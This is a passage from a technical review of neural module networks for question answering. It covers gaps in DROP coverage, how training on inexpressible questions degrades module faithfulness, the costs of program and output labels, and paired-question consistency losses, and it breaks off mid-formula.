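Mao and colleagues also trained the system on photographs, where its accuracy was similar to that of networks without fixed operations. For one question about a cake, the system selected a dish instead but still gave the correct answer, which makes the error harder to notice.

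## What happens when the modules cannot express the question?

A module network can reason as its program describes only if some combination of its modules can answer the question. The network's coverage is the share of questions for which such a combination exists. A fixed set of modules can cover all of CLEVR's generated questions, but may not cover the human-written questions in DROP.

*Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text* (Gupta, Lin and colleagues, 2019) tests its network on questions chosen to suit its modules. These questions, selected by their opening words, make up about a quarter of DROP and include ones that compare two dates, count touchdowns or ask who threw the longest pass. On them, the module network scored 77.4, and MTMSN, a model without named modules, scored 76.5. These F1 scores, out of 100, measure the word overlap between the predicted and correct answers.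 The module network did better at comparing numbers (92.7 against 85.1) but worse at counting (55.7 against 61.6).

They then added a module for adding or subtracting two numbers and tested the network on all of DROP. It scored 65.4, while MTMSN scored 72.8. If both models had kept their earlier scores on the covered quarter, the network would have scored about 61 on the rest and MTMSN about 72.

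### Questions without a suitable program

Gupta and colleagues give examples of questions that their modules can't express:

| Question | What the network would need |
|---|---|
| How many languages each had less than 115,000 speakers in the population? | A step that keeps only items below a given number |
| Which quarterback threw the most touchdown passes? | A separate tally for each player |
| In which quarter did the teams both score the same number of points? | A table of points by team and quarter |
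| How many points did the Packers fall behind during the game? | The other team's points, which the question doesn't mention |

The first gap looks easy to fill with one more module. For the other three questions, they say it is unclear how to design interpretable modules.

The parser still writes a program when the modules cannot express the question. For "Who caught the most touchdown passes?", it produced `relocate(find-max-num(find))`, which finds the touchdown with the largest number attached and returns the player. Suppose Smith caught touchdown passes of 5, 8 and 12 yards, and Jones caught one of 60 yards. The correct answer is Smith, but the program returns Jones.

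The right program can also depend on the paragraph. The parser treated "How many touchdown passes did Tom Brady throw in the season?" as a counting question and produced `count(find)`, but the paragraph stated the total, so the network only needed to look it up.

### How these questions damage working modules

The network of Gupta and colleagues learns its programs and modules together. For each question, training tries to increase

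J = Σ P(program | question) × P(correct answer | program)

where the sum runs over the programs that the parser considers most likely. Training can increase J by changing the parser or the modules. If no program is right for the question, the modules in a wrong program still change to make the correct answer more likely.

In the example with Smith and Jones, `find` could learn to select only Smith's three touchdowns. `find-max-num` would then pick the 12-yard pass, and `relocate` would correctly return Smith. But if `find` made the same selection for "How many touchdown passes were there?", the network would answer 3 instead of 4. The correct answer about Smith would also train the parser to use that program more often.

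Gupta and colleagues report that some of their network's errors on the full dataset came from `find` selecting the wrong text or `find-num` extracting the wrong number. They attribute these errors partly to training on questions that the modules can't express, so they trained their main model on a subset.

The damage should depend on whether a wrong program can produce the correct answer. *Teaching Neural Module Networks to Do Arithmetic* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples that show the difference. In one, the question asks for the combined length of two field goals, 47 and 49 yards. The original network used `find-num`, which can return only numbers that appear in the paragraph, so it could not answer 96. That program adds nothing to J, and its modules learn nothing from the question.

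The other question asks how many field goals Billy Cundiff kicked, including misses. The paragraph mentions three successful kicks in one place and two misses in another, and the original network used `count` and answered 2. Since `count` can output any number from 0 to 9, training can push the output towards the correct answer, 5, by making `find` select extra text or by making `count` include some mentions more than once. This kind of question harms faithfulness more than the other kind.

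Chen and colleagues also provide indirect evidence of damage. They ran the original network on an enlarged dataset in which 4,689 of 25,165 training questions needed addition or subtraction. Compared with the scores Gupta and colleagues had reported, it scored 1.5 to 6.4 points lower on four of the six original question types, and 0.3 and 3.7 points higher on the other two. The test sets differed, so the training questions may not explain the whole difference.

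### A module that can answer anything

Adding a module without a specific job is one way to avoid forcing a question into the wrong program. Subramanian and colleagues added `extract-answer`, which predicts where the answer starts and ends directly from the paragraph's word vectors. When the other modules can't express a question, the program can consist of `extract-answer` alone.

They trained the network with and without this module, and showed it no correct programs in either case. The faithfulness errors use the attention score described earlier, where lower is better.

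| Network | Answer F1 | Overall error | Error for `find` | Error for `filter` | Error for `relocate` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With `extract-answer` | 63.5 | 9.5 | 13.3 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| Without it | 60.8 | 6.9 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

The module adds 2.7 points to the answer score but makes the other modules less faithful. The difference for `find` is large. If the correct output had three separate stretches of text, an error 5.2 points lower would mean each stretch received nearly six times as much attention on average.

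The other modules suffer partly because they get less training. When the parser chooses `extract-answer`, they don't run and so learn nothing from that question. The formula for J shows how this can reinforce itself. Suppose the parser gives equal probability to `extract-answer` and to a program of several modules. Early in training, `extract-answer` might give the correct answer a probability of 0.6, and the longer program only 0.2. Then

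J = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4

The training signal for each program's modules is proportional to the program's contribution to J, so `extract-answer` receives 75% of the weight and the longer program 25%. The parser also learns to prefer `extract-answer`. Once it chooses `extract-answer` 90% of the time, the contributions are 0.54 and 0.02, and the longer program receives less than 4% of the weight. The longer program may never catch up, even on questions it could answer well.

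`extract-answer` also changes the text encoder, BERT, a language model that turns the words of the question and paragraph into vectors. Since `extract-answer` performs no separate reasoning steps, the encoder has to do the reasoning. To answer "Which player scored the longest touchdown?", it must find the touchdowns, compare their lengths and mark the right player in the vectors. `find` and `filter` use vectors from the same encoder, so their inputs may already contain information about the answer. Gupta and colleagues had predicted both problems.

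The published error of 9.5 doesn't capture everything lost, because the faithfulness test runs the gold program. If the parser chooses `extract-answer` in normal use, the trace has only one step and doesn't explain the answer. Subramanian and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

Concept bottleneck models have a similar problem when their list of concepts is incomplete and designers add a side-channel to pass extra information to the final predictor. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model relies on the side-channel. They replace the side-channel's content with something that doesn't depend on the input, then count how often the prediction stays the same. They also propose a training penalty for any difference between the predictions with and without the side-channel.

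Their analysis shows that a model may use a side-channel even when its concepts contain all the relevant information. Suppose the answer is yes if exactly one of two concepts is present. A predictor that only adds up weighted concepts can't express this rule, so it needs the side-channel. `extract-answer` may similarly end up answering questions for which the right modules exist but haven't yet learned their functions.

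*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses dropout, which slows the side-channel's learning by randomly switching off parts of it during training. The nearest equivalent for a module network would be to bar the parser from using `extract-answer` on some training questions, so that the other modules train more.

### Adding or removing specific modules

The other option is to add a module for each missing operation. Subramanian and colleagues did the reverse and removed the modules for sorting and comparison. This shortens the program for the longest touchdown from `find-max-num(find[touchdown])` to `find[touchdown]`, so `find` must also select the longest one. In one example, the `find` module of a network trained without those modules missed a 2-yard touchdown, although it should have selected every touchdown run.

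The overall results are harder to interpret. All three networks below learned from some correct programs, and one also learned from labels for the outputs of `find-num` and `find-date`.

| Network | Answer F1 | Overall error | Error for `find` |
|---|---|---|---|
| All modules, no output labels | 65.3 | 11.2 | 13.7 |
| All modules, with output labels | 65.7 | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| No sorting or comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 | 9.6 |

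Subramanian and colleagues write that faithfulness "deteriorates significantly to 8.4" without the sorting and comparison modules. That is a deterioration from the 6.5 of the network trained with output labels, but an improvement on the 11.2 of the network trained without those labels.

The paper doesn't specify whether the network without sorting modules had output labels. If it did, removing the modules increased the error by 1.9 and lowered the answer score by 1.9 points, which supports the paper's conclusion. If it didn't, removing them reduced the error by 2.8, which contradicts that conclusion. The missed touchdown shows that `find` can fail in the expected way, but these figures alone don't establish how much the missing modules contribute.

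Having the right module doesn't guarantee that `find` will do only its own job, either. `find-max-num` treats the numbers it receives as a probability distribution, imagines drawing three numbers from it, and calculates how likely each number is to be the largest:

P(largest = n) = P(number ≤ n)³ − P(number < n)³

In one paragraph that Gupta and colleagues use, a kicker scores field goals of 31, 38 and 39 yards. The table shows the probability of each answer to "How many yards was the longest field goal?", assuming that `find-num` makes no mistakes.

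| Output of `find` | 31 yards | 38 yards | 39 yards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three field goals, equally | 4% | 26% | 70% |
| Only the longest | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The faithful output gives the correct answer a probability of only 70%, so training on this question still pushes `find` to select the longest field goal by itself. As in the earlier collapse of `find` and `filter`, questions that need the whole list, such as "How many field goals were there?", instead push `find` to select every field goal.

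### Later attempts to widen coverage

Arithmetic was the largest gap in the original set of modules, since addition and subtraction account for nearly 40% of DROP's questions. Chen and colleagues added modules for both, which can be combined to handle three numbers. The addition module takes two probability distributions over the numbers in the paragraph and, for each possible sum, adds up the probabilities of all the pairs that produce it.

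On the enlarged dataset, the overall score rose from 57.5 to 75.2, and the score for addition and subtraction rose from 0.7 to 66.4. The new modules accounted for most of the overall gain. Questions with three numbers remained difficult, with a score of 41.2.

Chen and colleagues analyse answer scores and the causes of errors, but they don't score the modules' outputs. In their example, a paragraph contains the numbers 1, 5, 7 and 11, and a difference of 4 can come from 5 − 1 or 11 − 7, so the answer 4 doesn't show whether `find-num` picked the right numbers.

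This approach also becomes harder to extend because the modules list every possible result in advance. A paragraph with 20 numbers has 190 pairs to add but 1,140 groups of three. *Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Module Networks for Numerical Reasoning* (2021) criticises such designs for growing more complex with each harder operation, such as logarithms.

*Improving Numerical Reasoning Skills in the Modular Approach for Complex Question* (Guo, Li and Haffari, 2021) keeps the original question types and gives the number modules more information instead. Together with tighter rules for linking numbers to nearby text, this raised the score from 77.4 to 80.4. Half of the output of `find-num` now comes from the text that `find` selected, and half comes directly from words in the question, regardless of what `find` selected. The network could therefore reach the right number even when `find` selected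 the wrong event, and the trace would not show how. The paper reports only answer scores, so it is unknown how often this happens.

*Text Modular Networks* (Khot, Khashabi and colleagues, 2020) replaces the modules with two ready-made tools, a calculator and a model that answers simple factual questions. To find how long a sector took to rebound, the system writes one question about when the dip began (2002) and another about when the sector rebounded (2003), then subtracts the first year from the second. The tools don't change while the system learns to write these smaller questions, so a badly chosen question can't make them less accurate.

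The system still handles only 18.7% of DROP's training questions, and it can't count. On its part of the dataset, it scored 87.9, while a black-box model scored 91.6. On the questions it shares with the network of Gupta and colleagues, it scored 92.5 and their network scored 79.1. Khot and colleagues inspected 28 correct answers and found valid reasoning in 93% of them. This check is useful, but the sample is small and leaves out wrong answers.

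Other systems cover more words without adding a module for each. Earlier neuro-symbolic systems often had a fixed list of concepts such as "red" and "cube". *NeSyCoCo* (Kamali, Barezi and Kordjamshidi, 2024) uses one network for all concepts, which receives a vector for the word and the features of an object. Words with similar meanings have similar vectors, so the network can give sensible scores for a new word. The list of operations, such as counting and comparing, is still fixed, so a new word for "cube" would fit into this system more easily than a question that needs a separate tally for each player.

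*Meta Module Network for Compositional Visual Reasoning* extends the same idea to operations. GQA uses 48 functions, compared with 25 in CLEVR, and a standard module network needs a separate module for each function. The Meta Module Network instead has one general module that receives a description of the function, such as "filter, colour, pink". It answered 60.8% of GQA's questions correctly, compared with 55.7% for a standard module network.

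The researchers also removed all the training examples for four functions and then tested the network on them:

| Function | Standard module network | General module, no examples | General module, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify a shape | 50% | 61% | 74% |
| Find a related object by name | 5% | 23% | 49% |
| Filter by location | 50% | 77% | 86% |
| Choose between names | 50% | 62% | 79% |

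The standard network had no trained module for these functions, so it could only guess. The general module did better by drawing on similar functions, but it still scored 9 to 26 points lower than it did with training on examples.

In this project, unlike most of the others, the researchers checked intermediate outputs and found the 59% match described earlier. But the general module outputs a list of 512 numbers rather than a choice of boxes, so a small additional network translates the list into a box for the check. The next module receives the original numbers, which may contain information beyond the choice of box. For the four new functions, the researchers report only whether the final answer was right.

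## How many labels does it take to teach modules their jobs?

Restricting a module rules out some wrong behaviour but doesn't specify the right behaviour. Labels for the program or for the outputs of individual modules can specify it.

### Training without any programs

A network without program labels has to learn which modules a question needs while it is still learning what each module does. *Learning to Reason* introduced one network of this kind, N2NMN. Hu and colleagues compared four module networks on CLEVR, with and without expert programs:

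| Network | With expert programs | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| N2NMN | 83.7% | 69.0% |
| *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* | 96.9% | Does not converge |
| *Transparency by Design* | 99.1% | Not supported |
| Stack-NMN | 96.5% | 93.0% |

Without expert programs, N2NMN loses much more accuracy on some types of question than on others. It still answered 88.1% of questions about an object's size correctly, compared with 93.1% with expert programs. But when a question asked whether two objects had the same size, colour, material or shape, accuracy fell from between 83% and 93% to between 49% and 54%, about the same as guessing yes or no. These comparisons need a program with two branches, one for each object, which is hard to discover by trial and error.

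The expert programs were not perfect either. Hu and colleagues made them from CLEVR's own programs with hand-written rules, which matched each function to the module that took the same number of inputs and was likely to behave most similarly. After learning to copy these programs, N2NMN still scored close to chance on colour comparisons, at 52.5%. Exploring other programs raised its accuracy on them to 82.8%.

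Program labels also attach names to modules. In *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, the nine modules with two inputs, including `union` and `less_than`, all have the same design. Swapping the weights of those two modules, and their names in every program, would leave every answer unchanged. Training on answers therefore can't favour any of the 9! = 362,880 ways to assign the nine names, but program labels can, because they fix which module runs for which question.

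### How Stack-NMN chooses its modules

Stack-NMN needs expert programs less because it can mix the modules' results during training instead of choosing one module at a time. At each step, a small controller network gives every module's result a weight, and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose `Find` has a weight of 0.6 and `Transform` a weight of 0.4, but `Transform` would have led to a better answer. Shifting some weight to `Transform` improves the average slightly, so ordinary training can adjust the weights in the right direction. A network that picks a single module gets feedback only on that choice.

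The modules pass attention maps to one another through a memory stack. Each module takes its inputs from the top of the stack and puts its output back on top. For "Is the cube the same colour as the object left of the sphere?", the steps could be:

1. `Find[cube]` adds a map of the cube.
2. `Find[sphere]` adds a map of the sphere on top.
3. `Transform[left]` removes the sphere's map and adds a map of the object to its left.
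4. `Compare` removes both maps and outputs the answer.

The position in the stack is also a set of weights. If Aᵢ is the map in slot i and pᵢ is the weight on that slot, then

read: z = Σᵢ pᵢAᵢ
write z: Aᵢ becomes (1 − pᵢ)Aᵢ + pᵢz

Since these are only sums and products, training can work backwards through the stack too.

The mixing mostly disappears by the end of training. Hu and colleagues report that the network trained without expert programs puts an average of more than 98% of the weight on one module. The modules' designs also supply some of the information that program labels would. `Find` takes no map, `Transform` takes one and `And` is a fixed formula, so the three can't simply swap roles.

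Expert programs made almost no difference to Stack-NMN's scores on questions about photographs. On one version of a standard dataset, it scored 65.5% without them and 66.0% with them. On another version, it scored 64.1% without them and 64.0% with them. These questions depend more on recognising objects than on combining steps, and the expert programs came from an automatic grammatical parser.

High accuracy without program labels doesn't show that the modules do what their names say. People in the study described earlier found Stack-NMN's traces clear, but the study did not compare the modules' outputs with correct ones.

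### How few programs are enough?

The generic-module network can learn when only a small share of the questions are labelled with programs. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* trains it in three stages. The program writer first learns from the labelled questions. The modules then learn from all the questions, using the programs the writer produces. Finally, both parts train together by reinforcement learning.

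| Program labels | Accuracy on CLEVR | Accuracy on counting |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 88.6% | 79.7% |
| 18,000 | 95.4% | 90.1% |
| 700,000 | 96.9% | 92.7% |

Doubling the number of labels from 9,000 to 18,000 removes more than half of the wrong answers. The next 682,000 labels raise accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. CLEVR contains about 450,000 different programs, so the network with 18,000 labels was trained on at most 4% of them.

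*Probabilistic Neural-symbolic Models for Interpretable Visual Question Answering* (Vedantam, Desai and colleagues, 2019) reduced the number of labels to 1,000. Its network writes a program for a question and tries to reconstruct the question from the program. If the program for "How many red cubes are there?" leaves out "red", the reconstruction will probably fail. The network can therefore learn something about programs from questions that have no program label.

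| Average result with 1,000 program labels | Three-stage method | Vedantam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 63.1% | 93.9% |
| Correct answers | 79.4% | 95.5% |

The best run of the new method answered 97.7% of the test questions correctly, compared with 75.7% for the best run of the older one.

The figure of 1,000 does not count all the programs the network was trained on. Before training on questions, it learned what programs usually look like from all the programs in CLEVR's training set, without the matching questions. CLEVR comes with these programs, but for human-written questions someone would have to write them or generate them from rules. The averages cover only the best 15 of 20 runs, selected by how well they predicted programs. Even among those 15, program accuracy varied by about 9 points either side of the average.

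Vedantam and colleagues also tested training with very few labels on SHAPES, a dataset with 244 different yes-or-no questions about simple shapes on a grid. With programs for about 24 questions (10%), their network reached 94.5% and the older method reached 62.0%. With about 12 programs, their network reached 72.0%.

N2NMN had already reached 96.2% accuracy on SHAPES without training on any labelled programs. But Vedantam and colleagues argue that the programs it produced no longer explained its answers, because information from the question also reached the answer through the weights on the question's words. Their own network calculates the answer from only the program and the picture, so information from the question can reach the answer only through the program.

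The fixed operations and ordered questions that Mao and colleagues use, described earlier, let their system do without program labels on CLEVR altogether.

### What does a program cost?

Programs for human-written questions are fairly cheap to collect. In *Break It Down*, Wolfson, Geva and colleagues (2020) paid crowd workers $0.40 per question to break questions into simple steps. For the dogs sentence, these might include "return dogs" and "return #1 that are black". Pay averaged about $12 an hour, which implies about two minutes per question. In a quality check, 97.4% of the breakdowns were correct.

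Subramanian and colleagues automatically converted these breakdowns into the NLVR2 programs, which cover 26,311 training examples and 5,772 development examples, which researchers use to evaluate a network while they develop it. The collection has only 13,517 breakdowns for NLVR2, but NLVR2 reuses sentences with different photographs, and the same program applies each time a sentence is reused. At $0.40 each, the breakdowns cost about $5,400, or 17 cents for each of the 32,083 examples, close to the 18 cents per example that Suhr and colleagues paid for the sentences and answers.

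This doesn't reduce the labelling needed for module outputs, because the correct output of `find[dogs]` changes with every picture. *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?* (2022) points out that the breakdowns don't contain labels for these outputs.

Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) give prices for both kinds of label in *MoNaCo*, a set of 1,315 questions that require facts from many Wikipedia pages. They paid $0.50 for a breakdown, $0.20 for an intermediate answer with one item, and $0.50 for a list. At these rates, labelling the outputs of `find` and `filter` in `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))`, which are both lists, would cost $1.00, compared with $0.50 for the program. The count would be free because software can calculate it from the list.

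The cost gap between intermediate answers and breakdowns grows with the number of steps. MoNaCo needed 90,773 intermediate answers, which would cost about $20,700 with one worker per answer, compared with about $660 for the breakdowns. However, its questions are unusually long, and finding facts on Wikipedia is different work from drawing boxes around objects in images.

### Programs do not settle what modules return

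On DROP, program labels improved the answers but not the faithfulness of the modules. The network that Subramanian and colleagues trained with 4,000 programs, but without output labels, scored 65.3 on answers and had a faithfulness error of 11.2. The two networks compared earlier, which were trained without program labels, had lower answer scores but also lower errors, 9.5 and 6.9. Much of the difference comes from `filter`, whose error was 16.9, compared with 9.5 and 7.3 in the other two.

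Gupta and colleagues point out that a question about the shortest goal gives the network feedback about that goal only. The program label requires `find` to run but doesn't stop it from picking the shortest goal itself. This doesn't explain why the network did worse than networks without program labels, and Gupta and colleagues don't explain it either.

### Labelling numbers and dates in text

Gupta and colleagues produced module-output labels for DROP without annotators. For questions about the longest or shortest touchdown, a rule finds each "touchdown" in the paragraph and marks the nearest number as a correct output of `find-num`. Similar rules mark the dates or numbers nearest to the events or groups that a question compares. In their experiments, 2,000 of 20,000 training questions had program labels, and 1,000 of those also had output labels.

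Subramanian and colleagues used the same approach on all of DROP. They don't report how many questions had output labels, but if these questions were again a subset of the 4,000 with program labels, they made up at most about 5% of the training set.

| | Without output labels | With output labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer F1 | 65.3 | 65.7 |
| Overall faithfulness error | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| `find-num` and `find-date` | 13.0 | 7.6 |
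| `find` | 13.7 | 7.6 |
| `filter` | 16.9 | 10.7 |
| `relocate` | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The rules label only `find-num` and `find-date`, yet `find` and `filter` improve by about as much. The reason is that `find-num` gets its input from `find`. If Pᵢ is the attention that `find` gives to word i, and Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between word i and number j, then the output of `find-num` is

Nⱼ = Σᵢ PᵢAᵢⱼ

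and the extra training loss is −Σⱼ log Nⱼ, summed over the numbers that the rule marked.

Suppose each field goal in the earlier paragraph (31, 38 and 39 yards) is linked only to its own number. If `find` puts 0.98 of its attention on the longest and 0.01 on each of the others, `find-num` gives the three numbers the same shares. The loss is 9.23, almost all of it from the two shorter field goals. Moving a little attention to one of them reduces the loss nearly 100 times as fast as moving the same amount to the longest. The label for the numbers therefore trains `find` to select all three field goals.

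This depends on the links being correct. `find-num` could also satisfy the label by linking the longest field goal to all three numbers, and the label would then provide no training signal to change `find`. Gupta and colleagues discourage such links with a separate training objective that favours numbers close to the selected text.

None of the question types with output labels uses `filter`, so it must benefit indirectly. `filter` multiplies the attention from `find` by its own score for each word and rescales the result, so it can't recover a field goal that `find` has given no attention. When `find` improves, so does the input to `filter`.

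The rules produce some wrong labels. One DROP paragraph describes a "75 yards touchdown", a "3-yard TD run" and a "2-yard rushing TD". A rule that searches only for the word "touchdown" would mark the first and miss the other two. For a question about the longest touchdown, that label would reward `find` for selecting only the longest one, which is the error the label should prevent. The large improvement suggests that most labels were better than this.

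The labels improved the answers much less. Besides the gain of 0.4 points on all of DROP, Gupta and colleagues found a gain from 76.3 to 77.4 on their own subset. Someone who looked only at answer scores could easily conclude that the output labels were not worth the effort.

### Labelling boxes in photographs

For NLVR2, Subramanian and colleagues first trained `find` and `filter` on GQA's annotated photographs. They used questions such as "Are there any red cars?", whose programs contain only these two modules before the final yes-or-no step. To label the boxes that their own detector proposed, the researchers compared them with GQA's boxes:

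- If the IoU with a correct box is above 0.75, the label is 1.
- If it is below 0.25, the label is 0.
- If it is in between, the box has no label.

For two boxes of the same size, a sideways shift of less than a seventh of the width gives a 1, and a shift of more than three fifths gives a 0. Leaving out the middle range avoids forcing a yes or no on a box that covers half a car.

The extra loss is binary cross-entropy. For a box with label y and predicted probability p, it is

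−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Suppose `find[dogs]` has taken over the job of `filter[black]` and gives two black dogs 0.95 each, but a white dog and a black bag only 0.05 each. The white dog contributes 3.00 of the total loss of 3.15. A question about the number of black dogs would produce almost no error. As shown earlier, labelling `filter` alone would not expose this collapse.

After this pretraining, the network trained on NLVR2 with answers and programs but no output labels. The table shows the faithfulness F1 of three networks that use Graph-count, the `count` module that discounts overlapping boxes.

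| | No pretraining | Pretraining | Pretraining and hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.6% | 69.6% | 68.7% |
| Overall F1 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| `find` | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| `filter` | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| `with-relation` | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| `relocate` | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Pretraining raised faithfulness without lowering accuracy. `with-relation` improved although it had no labels, probably for the same reason that `filter` improved on DROP: it multiplies its own scores by the probabilities it receives. The best network also hides from a module the words it shouldn't use, which helps more after pretraining.

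Even the best network reaches only about half of the attainable 0.89, possibly because the labels stop after pretraining. The network then learns from NLVR2's answers, so its modules can drift away from what they learned on GQA. Subramanian and colleagues don't report faithfulness before and after this second stage, so the size of any drift is unknown. Labelling NLVR2's own photographs might prevent it, but would require someone to draw the boxes.

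### Is the loss of accuracy real?

The most faithful network answers 68.7% of NLVR2 examples correctly, and the network with the flexible `count` module answers 71.2%. Subramanian and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minimal, but they tested differences in faithfulness for significance, not the 2.5-point gap in accuracy.

The earlier margin of about 1.7 points, for chance differences on the 5,772 development examples, gives a rough answer. It is about twice the standard error of the gap, which, treating the two results as independent, is

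√(0.712 × 0.288 / 5,772 + 0.687 × 0.313 / 5,772) ≈ 0.0085

or 0.85 points. The true gap therefore probably lies between 0.8 and 4.2 points. If the networks disagreed about the answer to only 20% of the examples, the margin would shrink to about 1.2 points. On the other hand, many examples share a sentence and are not fully independent, which makes the margin larger.

The loss is therefore probably real, and it amounts to about 9% more wrong answers. The individual steps are harder to judge. Hiding words after pretraining lowers accuracy by 0.9 points, which could be chance. Accuracy was identical with and without pretraining, but the true difference could be a point or more in either direction.

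This calculation accounts only for variation from the choice of test examples. Training the same network again can also change its accuracy, and the paper gives only one accuracy figure for each network.

### Labels written by models

Language models have greatly reduced the labelling needed to get programs. In 2020, the parser that Wolfson and colleagues trained on their breakdowns produced correct ones only 54% of the time. *A Neurosymbolic Agent System for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2025) describes newer systems that use a large language model to write the program, with no program labels for the task. According to the paper, these programs can contain wrong steps or call modules that don't exist, so they still need checking.

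Models can also reduce the cost of checking intermediate answers. For MoNaCo, Wolfson and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each single-answer question and then judge whether its answer agreed with the worker's. They paid a second worker only when the two disagreed. They didn't trust models with lists, so two people answered every list question. This limits the saving for module networks, because `find` and `filter` return lists.

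Replacing the annotator altogether with a model is riskier, especially if the model never sees the images. *Ambient @ EgoProactive 2026* (2026) tested this for an assistant that watches first-person video and decides when to speak. A language model wrote training labels from written descriptions of the video. A small model trained on these labels scored 0.49 on separate validation data, compared with 0.59 when trained on an unrelated set of real recordings. The paper concluded that the labels were too weakly connected to what was visible.

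Their alternative is an agent that queries a vision model about up to twelve parts of each clip. It records what was visible at the time of each label, and also marks when the assistant should stay silent and why. A module network would similarly need labels both for the boxes that `find[dogs]` should select and for those it should reject. A vision model could probably supply these for dogs, but it may be least reliable for rare objects such as safety pins, where `find` most needs labels.

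## Can modules be kept faithful without labelling their outputs?

Researchers who don't know a module's correct output may still know that two of its outputs should be the same. "What was the shortest field goal?" and "How many field goals were scored?" both require a list of every field goal in the paragraph, so `find[field goals]` should return the same result for both. In *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models*, Gupta and colleagues make this agreement a training objective.

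### Making two outputs agree

The two outputs can differ even though `find` receives the same words, because BERT's vector for "field goals" in the first question can also encode "shortest". This lets `find` select only the shortest field goal.

If P and Q are the attention that `find` gives to the paragraph in the two questions, the extra training loss is the symmetric KL divergence

D(P, Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Qᵢ) + Σᵢ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ/Pᵢ)

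The loss is 0 when the outputs are identical and grows as they differ more. For the earlier paragraph with field goals of 31, 38 and 39 yards, the loss is 2.96 if `find` spreads its attention equally over the three goals for the counting question but puts 0.98 on the shortest goal and 0.01 on each of the others for the second question.

The loss compares only the two outputs, so neither needs a label, and the second question doesn't need an answer. The method still needs programs to identify which steps two questions share. All 18,299 training questions had a program, either from heuristic rules or from the crowd workers' breakdowns described earlier.

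Hiding words from a module, as Subramanian and colleagues did for NLVR2, also removes context that the module needs. Pairing questions leaves that context available and penalises `find` only when its output differs between two questions for which it should be the same.

### Where the pairs come from

Gupta and colleagues obtained pairs in three ways. They first searched DROP for questions about the same paragraph that use `find` to look for the same thing, described in similar words. The questions also had to name the same people or places, because the similarity measure gives a high score even to phrases about different players, such as "Jay Feely's field goal" and "Janikowski's field goal".

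They then wrote new questions from templates. For example, "Who kicked the longest field goal?" becomes "What were the field goals?" or "Who kicked the shortest field goal?" Some of the new questions are ungrammatical, such as "When did the Battle of Rullion Green?", but they still contain the right words for `find`.

Finally, a language model wrote questions about numbers and dates in the paragraphs. Gupta and colleagues left out football reports, where the model tended to write questions such as "How many yards was the TD pass?" about paragraphs with several touchdown passes.

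| Source of pairs | Training questions with a pair | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No pairs | 0 | 70.3 |
| Questions already in DROP | 6,039 (7,018 pairs) | 71.0 |
| Templates | 10,882 | 72.3 |
| Questions written by a model | 2,079 (2,632 new questions) | 71.2 |
| All three | Not reported | 73.5 |

The gain from 70.3 to 73.5 is statistically significant. It also puts the network slightly above MTMSN, the model without named modules, which scored 72.8 on the same questions.

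### What pairing does to the modules

The modules' outputs improved far more than the answers. The table uses the attention error described earlier, where lower is better.

| | Without pairs | With all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 46.3 | 13.0 |
| `find` | 14.3 | 4.4 |
| `filter` | 21.0 | 5.7 |
| `find-num` and `find-date` | 30.6 | 8.3 |
| `find-min-num` and `find-max-num` | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| `project` | 0.9 | 1.4 |

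The loss applies only to `find`, but `filter`, `find-num` and `find-date` build on its output and also improved. `project`, the new name for `relocate`, got slightly worse, and Gupta and colleagues don't explain why. On a question with one correct span, an error of 0.9 means the span receives about 41% of the attention, and an error of 1.4 means it receives about 25%.

These errors can't be compared with the 11.2 and 6.5 that Subramanian and colleagues reported for DROP, because the overall scores are on different scales and the networks were trained differently. The 2020 networks learned from all of DROP, with programs for about 5% of the questions, whereas the 2021 networks learned only from questions that their modules can express, with a program for each. The 13.0 doesn't show that pairing works less well than output labels, and neither paper compares the two methods directly.

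### Agreeing on the wrong output

Two outputs can agree even when both are wrong. Gupta and colleagues examined this on questions about the longest item, shortest item and number of items, using template pairs for some or all three types. The errors come from a smaller set of questions, so they can be compared only within this table.

| Question types with pairs | F1, longest and shortest | F1, counting | Faithfulness error |
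|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1 | 36.2 | 110.4 |
| Longest and counting | 81.4 | 43.0 | 99.2 |
| Longest and shortest | 85.5 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| All three | 85.4 | 58.8 | 25.9 |

The error hardly fell with question pairs for finding the longest item and for counting. The network could select only the 39-yard field goal for "What was the longest field goal?" and do the same for the template question "What were the field goals?" The outputs would match, so the loss would be 0, and the answer to the first question would be correct. The training data has no answer to the template question, so the mistake goes uncorrected.

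A counting question about the same paragraph should reveal a wrong list, since the correct count is 3. But a paragraph may not have such a question, and the `count` module is also learned, so it could adapt to the wrong list.

Adding pairs for the shortest item closes this loophole. The output for the same template question now has to match the outputs for both the longest and the shortest goal, and a list with only the 39-yard goal gives the wrong answer for the shortest.

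Another loophole remains if there are no pairs for counting. `find` could select the 31-yard and 39-yard goals and leave out the 38-yard one. Training even favours this list. Under the formula for `find-max-num` given earlier, which imagines three draws from the list, the correct answer gets a probability of

1 − (1/2)³ = 88%

from the two extremes, compared with 70% from the complete list. The same holds for the shortest goal. This could explain why the error was still 56.5 with pairs for longest and shortest, and why it fell so much further once counting questions, which need the middle goal, were included.

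### Keeping numbers close to their events

The earlier network of Gupta and colleagues uses a different constraint that needs no labels. In their first experiments, `find-num` often linked an event to a number in a distant part of the paragraph. They added a loss based on the assumption that a number usually appears near the event it describes. If Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between word i and number j, the loss is

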